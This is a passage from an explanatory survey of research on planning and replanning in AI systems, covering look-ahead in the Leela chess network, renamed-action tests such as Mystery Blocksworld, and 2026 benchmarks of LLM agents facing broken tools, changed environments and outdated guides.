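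In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. The researchers made many small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker network, which should exclude differences that can be detected with simple rules of thumb.

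They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered puzzle. This combines the two kinds of counterfactual board, since the altered position is a real input and the researchers transfer only part of its effect. Replacing the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

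Leela also has a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

These results are hard to explain by rules that consider only the first move. But an elaborate enough pattern, such as "a rook can mate on this file if that pawn leaves", might produce similar results without anything like a search. Comparing Leela with a weaker network rules out only the patterns the weaker network has learned. The researchers also chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, keeping the 22,500 out of 900,000 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands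 on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn takes a sacrificed knight. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions.

Cruz continued this work on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) then argued that habits learned from the training data can override look-ahead. If so, Leela may work out a good continuation and still choose a different move, and a test that scores only its moves would wrongly suggest that it had not looked ahead.

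## Can models plan when the rules or the names are changed?

The chess models in the last section were given unusual positions, but the rules stayed the same. Experimenters can also change what actions do, or change only the actions' names. These two changes are easy to confuse, but a failure under one means something different from a failure under the other.

Suppose the small town changes its words for directions, so that "blue" means east and "red" means north. The old plan "east, east, east" still works once an agent translates it into "blue, blue, blue". But if the high street becomes one-way westbound, the old plan fails however it is translated, because the agent can no longer move east along that street.

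More exactly, let T(s, a) be the state that follows when an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let T′ do the same for the changed environment. A change only renames things if there is a one-to-one dictionary, φ for states and ψ for actions, such that for every state and action

T′(φ(s), ψ(a)) = φ(T(s, a))

If the same renaming is applied throughout a problem, including its start and goal, each old solution translates into a new one of the same length, so the new problem takes exactly as much search as the old one. Some apparent rule changes are also renamings. For example, if "left" and "right" trade effects in a video game, a player can swap the two words in any old plan and it will still work.

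An agent that knows the new names and still fails has probably been relying on the old words, though it may still have a good model of the original environment that it can only use in familiar language. An agent that fails after a rule change may have memorised solutions, but it may also have misunderstood the new rule or found it harder to plan with. Passing after a renaming is weaker evidence of planning than passing after a rule change, because the agent could translate the problem back into the old names and recite a solution it already knows.

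### Familiar tasks under an unfamiliar rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other language models on 11 tasks, each in a usual and an altered version. In the altered versions, for example, the models added numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or worked out what programs would do in a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

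In the chess task, a model had to classify the first four moves of a game as legal or illegal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, which changes which openings are legal. A knight can normally open the game by moving from g1 to f3, but a bishop on g1 can't move until a pawn moves out of its way. The pieces move as before, so this alters the starting position more than the rules.

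A wrong answer on an altered task could simply mean that the model had ignored the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to check whether it had taken in the change. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 usually did well on these checks but consistently did worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones. In most cases the models still beat random guessing on the altered tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over.

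These results are from 2023 and don't describe current models, but they are still useful for judging the objection that altered tasks are simply harder. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. How often a base appears in the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than how hard it is. Smaller bases might be harder because their sums run to more digits on average, but then base 8 should be harder than base 9. Larger bases might be harder because they have more digit symbols to handle, but then base 16 should be harder than base 11.

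A model does better on what it has seen more often, and the test is meant to detect this. Someone who has learned carrying as a general procedure can use it in base 9, though perhaps slowly at first. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its performance gap in the less familiar bases but did not close it.

This kind of control isn't available for every task. A model asked to name a note from a well-known melody in a new key may recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it, as musicians often do. A lower score could come from that extra step.

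### Atari games with small changes

When an agent learns by playing a game, experimenters can change the game after training. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues tested this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained a standard deep reinforcement learning agent on the normal game, then moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks or put an obstacle in the middle of the screen. The agent's scores fell sharply, although the ball bounced as before. A program that had learned separate rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a wall, handled both changes without retraining.

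An obstacle in the middle makes Breakout harder, so a lower score may just reflect the added difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. People did as well or better on the simplified games, while trained agents often did much worse. In normal Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to track the paddle instead of the ball. This habit fails in a simplified version where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Extra difficulty can't explain a drop of this kind. Unfamiliarity can, but the simplified games were unfamiliar to the people too.

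### Blocksworld in disguise

The best-known renaming test uses Blocksworld, an old planning puzzle in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the puzzle's four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and it can't lift a block that has another on top.

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps these rules but replaces the words. The example below shows a small problem in both wordings.

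| | Ordinary wording | Mystery wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A; A and B are on the table; C and B are clear; the hand is empty | C craves A; planet A, planet B; province C, province B; harmony |
| Goal | A is on B | A craves B |
| Step 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| Step 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| Step 3 | pick up A | attack A |
| Step 4 | stack A on B | overcome A from B |

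The model also receives the rules in the new words. For example, it may "feast C from A" only if C craves A, province C holds and there is harmony. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) calls this version deceptive because the words have misleading associations. Other versions use meaningless random strings.

In tests by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of ordinary Blocksworld problems and fewer than 5% of Mystery ones. In 2024 they tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones.

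Newer models have closed most of the remaining gap on problems of this size. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, solved an average of 97% of problems across four sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a logistics puzzle with disguised names. Its scores varied by only about one percentage point between sets, so it must have solved nearly all the Mystery problems. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, with much more variation.

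The usual Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated new ones with up to 477 blocks, along with problems from seven other planning puzzles. They made a copy of each problem with the names replaced by random strings, and checked every plan with a program. For comparison, they ran the same 360 problems through Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of a 2023 competition. Renaming can't affect such a program because it uses only the structure of the problem.

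| System | Blocksworld, ordinary (of 45) | Blocksworld, renamed | All puzzles, ordinary (of 360) | All puzzles, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

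GPT-4.1 solved no problems when the names were changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer than before and nearly matched the planning program. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

The newest models might recognise some puzzles despite the new names, but recalling known solutions can't account for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight puzzles, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, and never recognised the other four. If its success had depended on recognition, renaming should have lowered the score far more on the puzzles it did not recognise. But the number of solutions fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised puzzles and from 141 to 134 on the others.

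The model wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so some of the remaining losses may come from running out of space. Even when renaming doesn't change how much search a planning program needs, it may take a language model more work, because the model has to keep track of meaningless strings.

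*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless tokens. This is a matched control because every solution still works when its names are replaced in the same way.

| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
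| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. Its extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring columns could easily be chance, but the overall drop of 11 problems is less likely to be. The same blocks in the same positions were harder for this model when it couldn't use the ordinary meanings of the words.

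### Tools with new names

Renaming matters in practice because developers change software commands. An LLM agent is often improved by fine-tuning it on records of a stronger model completing tasks. From these records, the agent may learn what each tool does or only which words to write. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens in 16 environments, including a text-based household, a science laboratory and an online shop.

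One version of the test replaced the action names with synonyms, so that "go to" became "navigate to", and the other replaced them with meaningless symbols. In both versions, the change was announced: the prompt listed the new names and described in detail what each action does. The table shows scores for the same models before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and environment | Fine-tuned? | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
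|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, household | no | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, household | yes | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma3-12B, household | no | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, household | yes | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, laboratory | no | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, laboratory | yes | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, shop | no | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, shop | yes | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

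The models without fine-tuning serve as a control for difficulty. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on the household tasks with the new names, which suggests that the names didn't make the tasks harder. Fine-tuning raised its score with the original names but lowered it with either set of new ones. In the laboratory, fine-tuned Gemma3-12B lost much of its gain with the new names but still did far better than the untuned model, so it had also learned something useful about the tasks.

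The control is imperfect because some untuned models scored so low in the shop that renaming could hardly lower their scores. In another benchmark's version of the shop, GPT-5 mini, which had no such fine-tuning, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols. Renaming can evidently lower scores for reasons other than fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned agents' mistakes often showed that they were repeating old commands. In the household task, one agent wrote "go to desk 1". The environment returned a message that the action was invalid and that the agent should use "navigate to" instead. The agent then wrote "go to drawer 1", repeating the old command even though it had been given the new one. Untuned models rarely made this mistake, except in a database task.

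To measure the habit, Gu and colleagues also let agents choose between the old name and a synonym for each action, with both names working equally well. If an agent uses the old names *n* times and the synonyms *m* times in a task, its preference in that task is (n + 1)/(m + 1). The overall score, called interface reliance, is the geometric mean of these ratios over all *K* tasks:

IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log((n + 1)/(m + 1)) ]

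A score of 1 means no preference. An agent that used old names nine times and synonyms zero times in one task, and used each three times in another, would score √(10 × 1), or about 3.2. Each agent did the tasks twice, with the two sets of names listed in opposite orders.

AgentLM-70B, an agent fine-tuned on similar records, scored 9.9 in the household, compared with 1.2 for untuned Qwen3-14B. AgentLM-70B scored only 0.93 in the shop, even though renaming there had cut its success from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. An agent can therefore fail without the old names even if it shows no preference for them when they are available.

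How much an agent relies on names also depends on its training. Gu and colleagues found the largest drops mostly in environments with many different actions and few examples of each. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for longer on database tasks, its score with new names fell and then recovered, but the drop did not appear in its score with the original names.

### Learning a world before it changes

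In all these language-model tests, the prompt states the new rules or names. An agent in an unfamiliar place has to work out the rules for itself before it can notice that one has changed. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a two-part test of this ability. The agent first explores an environment with no reward and no score, and can reset it as often as it likes. When it decides it is ready, it gets a scored task in the same environment or an altered version.

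AutumnBench runs the test in 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like plant growth. Each world has three tasks. In one, the agent watches a partly hidden recording and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options. In another, it has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern without using the reset. Only the third task, change detection, alters a rule. The world starts out normal, then one of its rules changes, and the agent has to say exactly when.

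The experimenters recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Their human score is 90.2%, compared with 27.5% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models they first tested. A 2026 update added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on hidden frames and 19.8% on change detection.

The gap is large, but the human figure is the 80th-percentile score among the 20 attempts at each problem, chosen to represent someone who is making an effort rather than a typical person. The models had one attempt each and received the grid as lists of colour names, while people saw a picture.

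The scores also need baselines. Random guessing gets one in six of the hidden frames right. An agent that acts at random reaches the planning goal about 40% of the time if it has 1,000 steps. For change detection, an answer at the right step or one step early scores 1, and any earlier answer scores 0. If the change happens at step t* and the agent names a later step *t*, the score is

1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) · e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

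If the rule changes at step 20 and the agent answers 40, it scores 0.71. Even a very late answer scores about 0.2. Random actions trigger the change within 1,000 steps about 80% of the time, so an agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then named the last step could expect to score at least 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19.8%, barely better than that.

An agent can score low even when it knows the rules. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world. It still did worse than people on all three tasks, partly because it could search only a limited distance ahead and many of the worlds involve chance. Scores also depended on how the instructions were worded. On a sample of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet's score ranged from 6% to 26% across four prompts.

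The records of free exploration suggest where the five original models went wrong. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were doing nothing, and after a reset people often repeated much of what they had just done. This is a sensible way to find out whether one's own action caused an event. Resets and waiting combined made up less than 7% of the models' actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a new observation contradicted a rule they had inferred, but used the old rule anyway.

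People also saw more of the rules in action before the test, an average of 92.5%, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had seen more of the rules in action. An agent can't notice a change in a rule it never discovered, so some of the failures in the altered worlds probably resulted from incomplete exploration before the change.

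## How well do LLM agents replan when paths, tools or instructions change?

The language models in the last section mostly read about a change before they started planning. In real use, a tool may break or a price may rise when an LLM agent is halfway through its plan, and often nobody tells it. Several tests from 2026 examine agents in this situation. An older test shows how much of the difficulty used to come from planning itself.

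### Blocked doors in text puzzles

In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models text puzzles that included the six-room world. The puzzles used six layouts, some with 15 or 16 rooms in tightly connected clusters, and some versions replaced the rooms with people or objects. In a typical detour prompt, a longer way to the richest room is added, the usual door to it no longer opens, and the model has to choose which room to enter from the lobby. The three OpenAI models answered every prompt 30 times at each of three levels of randomness, and the others answered once per level. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

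| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Most valuable route, nothing changed | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
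| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-4 did almost as well on detours as on finding the most valuable route in an unchanged world. Its main difficulty was planning more than a step or two ahead, whether or not anything had changed. Policy revaluation was the hardest of these tasks for both GPT models, and Claude 1 did about as badly on it as on goals three steps away. An agent with a successor representation would fail at policy revaluation too, but it would also fail at transition revaluation, where these models scored about as well as on reward revaluation. The averages mix easy and hard layouts, so inferring a mechanism from them is risky.

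On the clustered layouts, GPT-4's plans often failed. When it had to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others. Typical errors on these layouts were inventing doors, going round in circles and taking needlessly long routes. The models could still correctly list which room each door led to. A complete list of connections contains everything the map does, so the models may have had trouble searching the map, though Momennejad and colleagues suggest that they did not understand it. Instructions that described a systematic search helped on some of the harder puzzles, but not consistently.

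Newer reasoning models can search much further, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the large Blocksworld problems. The nearest recent equivalent in navigation is a text-based grid game from February 2026. The best models won about half of their games on the smallest grid, but they had to deal with much more than a blocked door.

### Five tests from 2026

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) introduces the grid game. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. It has to collect three key fragments and open a door while hazards spread across the grid. Every 25 steps the conditions shift, which can make moves less reliable or more heavily penalized. Every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another square, and every 100 steps the agent's abilities get worse.

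In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a guide to a village, a kitchen or a dungeon, then altered either the guide or the place so that the two no longer matched. For example, a road in the guide might be closed for construction. They kept every task solvable.

The other three tests use software tools. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *STT-Arena*, a set of 227 tasks in which the time or the agent's location triggers a change partway through. For example, fares might change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. Before accepting a task, they ran the original plan in the changing environment to confirm that it failed.

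Zhu and colleagues ran 400 tasks once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A tool can return an explicit error, such as "tool not found", or a wrong output in the normal format, such as a negative price or the weather for a different city, and either fault can be temporary or permanent. The tasks have four structures. In the first, there is only one way to do the job. In the second, another tool can replace the faulty one. In the third, the agent may need a different chain of tools. The fourth combines several such choices in one longer task.

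In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of four things an agent works from: the user's request, the written procedure, the record of earlier conversation or the description of the tools. They left something out, added something irrelevant or put in an error, for a total of 12 kinds of change. They tested ten models on all 12, using 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law and 25 tasks with ordinary software.

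| Test | When the change comes | Is the agent told? | Comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026 | during the game | warned that the world may change; a log marks some events | runs with one disturbance at a time | Gemini 3 Pro wins 50% on the smallest grid |
| Fu and colleagues, March 2026 | guide is wrong from the start | no | correct guide, no guide, people | GPT-4.1 mini reaches 65% of destinations in a changed village, 85% with a correct guide |
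| Hui and colleagues, May 2026 | during the task | no | original plan, which must fail | Claude Opus 4.6 completes 35.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | at the first call of a chosen tool | half the runs include a general warning | same tasks without faults | averaged over faults, GPT-5.5 completes 31.2% unwarned, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.3% warned |
| Xu and colleagues, October 2026 | before the start | no | same tasks unaltered | GPT-5.6-Sol scores 80.6 on professional tasks (85.5 unaltered) and 29.7 on software tasks (34.0) |

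The scores also measure different things. Hui and colleagues use a program to check the final state of the environment, and some of their tasks become impossible partway through. The agent passes those tasks only if it recognises that they are impossible and tells the user. Zhu and colleagues likewise count stopping as a success when no working route is left. The professional tasks allow partial credit, so a score of 80.6 on them is an average mark, not a share of tasks completed.

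A low score does not necessarily mean that an agent replans poorly. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models took between 23 and 43 steps on average in the games they won. Most of these games must have ended before step 50, when the game first moves the agent, and long before step 100, when the agent's abilities change. Some losses may be due to bad luck. The agent needs three key fragments but the default layout contains only two, so it has to get the third from a hidden cell or from a special tile that gives a key at most half the time.

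Disturbances don't always make the game harder. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game in which the only disturbance was being moved every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the grid that way. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran only five games at each setting, so this could be chance.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, all ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both groups, by an average of 21.8% on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. But among the five models with detailed results, adding irrelevant information lowered scores on the professional tasks more than any other type of change. This change resembles a matched control because it leaves the original solution valid, so the result suggests that much of the loss on those tasks came from distraction rather than from having to find a new solution.

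### Noticing that something is wrong

Spiers and Gilbert describe three stages in a detour: detecting the change, inhibiting the current plan and selecting another course. The faults that Zhu and colleagues used help to separate the first stage from the last. A single retry fixes both a temporary error and a temporary wrong output, but only the error is explicit, so the difference between their scores mostly measures how well agents notice the fault. Temporary and permanent errors are equally explicit, but after a permanent one the agent has to find another route or stop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in June 2026, first without and then with a warning that tools may fail.

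| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong output | Permanent wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 → 71.3 | 34.8 → 46.8 | 12.0 → 25.5 | 9.8 → 19.8 |

Without a warning, all three models coped fairly well with temporary errors but almost never with temporary wrong outputs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56 percentage points lower on temporary wrong outputs than on temporary errors, and 33 points lower on permanent errors than on temporary ones, so failing to notice a problem lowered its score more than having to reroute. With a warning, the two drops were about equal for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 22 and 23 points, but failing to notice still caused the larger drop for the other two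 models.

The instructions may explain some of this trust in bad data. The standard prompt required agents to take every fact from a tool, never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge, and not to skip any part of the task. Besides mentioning possible faults, the warning included instructions to check whether values made sense and to stop if a step was impossible. So, as with the changes that Singh and colleagues announced, the improvement can't all be credited to better detection.

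Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original, looking for written signs that the agent had noticed a problem. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it expressed passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The agent never voiced a suspicion that the instructions, records or tools were at fault. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the answer.

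These 30 runs were all failures, so they can't show how often agents notice a problem and recover. They also come from the model whose score on the professional tasks fell the most, from 88.0 to 47.0. An agent might notice a problem without writing it down.

One failed run shows how an agent can miss a gap even when the answer is close by. The task was to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. Companies are often valued at a multiple of their yearly earnings, and here the calculation uses the buyer's multiple (17.1), the multiple it paid (4.5) and the earnings of the company it bought (466 million dollars):

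(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

Xu and colleagues deleted the number 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in the slides the agent could read. The agent searched the slides only for the earnings figure, which its procedure mentioned. The user had also asked it to keep the buyer's multiples constant, which was a clue that the calculation needed them, but the agent dismissed this as irrelevant. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0 million dollars, which is the price of the company, not the value added. It could have reread the slides or asked the user, who would have supplied the missing number.

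Agents may find it harder to notice a wrong tool description than a missing tool. In tests on another model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. Xu and colleagues point out that a false description causes no error message. But there were only 19 cases of each kind, so the net loss was four tasks with rewritten descriptions and one with missing tools.

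### Letting go of the old plan

An agent may notice a change, and even find a way around it, but still stick to its plan. Fu and colleagues describe an agent that had to collect ingredients for a dish. Its guide said to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent found raw corn for sale at the store but decided not to buy any because the guide said that corn came from the farm. Instead, it planned to prepare its other ingredients while it waited for the corn to ripen.

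In another of their examples, the agent failed earlier. Its guide, written in summer, told it to turn left after a group of green firs and some red bushes. When the agent reached them in winter, it noted that they were covered in snow, decided that they didn't match the guide and walked past the turning. The agent saw the difference but did not work out that the season had changed, so it isn't obvious whether this counts as a failure to notice.

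Zhu and colleagues give an example of stopping too late. A tool for converting dates kept returning corrupted data, and no other tool could do the job. One model recognised this and stopped. Another noticed the corruption but still passed the data to the next tool.

Hui and colleagues found three recurring errors in their failed runs: acting on an outdated state, misdiagnosing what had changed, and not checking the result after adapting. The first could mean that the agent missed the change or ignored it, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. The other two occur after an agent has noticed something, so better detection alone would not prevent them.

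Following an outdated guide can be better than having no guide. In the village, GPT-4.1 mini reached 65% of its destinations when the surroundings had changed since the guide was written, but only 30% without a guide. People reached 78% and 44%, although only five took part. Compared with having a correct guide, the change lowered people's success rate by 18 percentage points and the model's by 20, so the model coped about as well as they did on this task. In the dungeon, the same kind of change lowered the model's success rate by 28 points, while people did no worse than with a correct guide.

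An outdated guide could be worse than none for weaker models. GPT-4o mini reached 24% of its destinations with an outdated guide and 32% with no guide.

Telling agents to distrust the guide can also make them perform worse. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues warned agents about the kind of flaw to expect and showed them an example of recovery. Their success rate rose from 48% to 60% in a kitchen where stored ingredients had gone missing, but fell from 65% to 58% when the guide was correct, because agents second-guessed good advice and made unnecessary changes.

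### Finding another way

The same warning did not help with roadworks. When the guide gave directions by counting squares, agents reached 90% of destinations on open roads, but only 8% when construction blocked the way and 6% when they were also warned that the guide might be wrong. They needed a new route through the village, which the warning did not provide, and they could see only a 3 × 3 area at a time.

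In the tool tests, whether models found another way depended heavily on how much of the plan had to change. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that two models completed after a permanent fault, without and with the warning.

| Model | Way around the fault | No fault | Open error | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | another tool | 81 | 55 → 70 | 7 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | another chain of tools | 79 | 23 → 35 | 6 → 16 |
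| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | another tool | 74 | 68 → 75 | 21 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | another chain of tools | 74 | 38 → 41 | 7 → 12 |

When the error was obvious and a single tool could replace the broken one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell very little. When it needed a different chain of tools, its success rate fell by about half, and the warning raised it by only three points. The fault was just as visible in both cases, and the model did equally well on both groups of tasks when there was no fault. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that agents have trouble making a new plan, not just realising that they need one.

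When a permanent error left no other way to do the task, the agent was supposed to stop and report the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 9% of tasks without the warning and 60% with it. The 9% figure is weak evidence of how well it can plan, because the standard prompt included an instruction to complete every part of the task.

A successful recovery involves all three stages. In one task from Zhu and colleagues, the agent needed a weather alert, which it could get through several chains of tools, but the first alert tool it used kept returning corrupted data. The model that succeeded noticed that the data was corrupted, recognised that the fault was permanent, and finished the task using a chain without the faulty tool. Another model, given the same fault, never completed a working chain. When the fault was temporary, the successful model called the tool again and got clean data, while the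 failing model passed the corrupted data on to the next step.

Agents sometimes recover only after much trial and error. Successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on altered tasks than on the originals, though the median hardly changed, because a few very long runs caused most of the increase. In one run that Xu and colleagues examined, the earlier conversation mentioned a search tool that wasn't available and included advice to check the real tool descriptions. The agent guessed at formats instead and made its first working call at step 6, whereas it made the same call at step 2 in the unaltered task.

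A new plan also helps only if the agent can carry it out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested three small models on live websites and found that turning a plan into the right clicks was a bigger obstacle than making the plan. One round of replanning still improved the models' results considerably.

With robots, repairing the old plan may achieve more than writing a new one. In *DiMuRe*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) reported that simulated robot programs completed all 90 undisturbed tasks but only 58.7% of 801 runs with planned disturbances, such as an object moving or slipping from the gripper. Local repairs, such as shifting a recorded grasp to the object's new position, raised this to 77.7%. Letting a language model write new code, with up to 400 extra steps to carry it out, raised it to 81.9%.

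### Does replanning improve as fast as ordinary task success?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovering from faults is a separate ability that larger models do not acquire automatically. They compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in size, the share of ordinary tasks the models completed rose by 17.9 percentage points, while the share of faults they recovered from rose by 4.9 points.

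Six models are a small sample for such a trend, and they differ in more than size. Qwen3.5-397B is about eleven times as large as Qwen3.5-35B, from the same family, but they completed nearly the same share of the ordinary tasks (42.0% and 41.5%). Most of the trend must therefore come from differences between families, including how each was trained. All six models also recovered poorly from wrong outputs, which make up half of the faults, so any trend there can only be small.

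The outdated guides give a different result. Fu and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, with 14 billion and 235 billion parameters.

| Setting | Correct guide, 14B | Correct guide, 235B | Changed surroundings, 14B | Changed surroundings, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 58 | 58 | 28 | 31 |
| Kitchen | 88 | 93 | 46 | 72 |
| Dungeon | 45 | 69 | 28 | 42 |

On average, the larger model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the smaller one with a correct guide and about 14 points higher in changed surroundings. This difference is too small to show that coping with change improves faster, but the results show no sign of the lag that Zhu and colleagues found. Both Qwen3 models are older than those they compared.

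Xu and colleagues also compared their ten models by score on a general ability index instead of by size. On average, the three highest-scoring models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3) lost less than half the share of their original scores that the other seven lost. Across all ten, however, the relationship between index score and loss was too weak to rule out chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but on the professional tasks Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will cope with a particular kind of change.

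Training a model to replan may matter more than its size. Hui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,212 records of tasks that change partway through, after editing out recurring errors, and then had it practise on more such tasks. It completed 27.2% of their test tasks, about as many as GLM-5.1, one of the stronger open-weight models, but fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. The training and test tasks came from the same process, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that process produces without getting better at replanning elsewhere.

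## How do the results of these tests fit with what probes find?

When an LLM agent fails after its environment changes, its actions often don't show whether it lacked the right information or had it and didn't use it. Researchers can use a probe to look for the information directly. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the agent chooses its moves, so probe results also need checking.

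### What a successful probe shows

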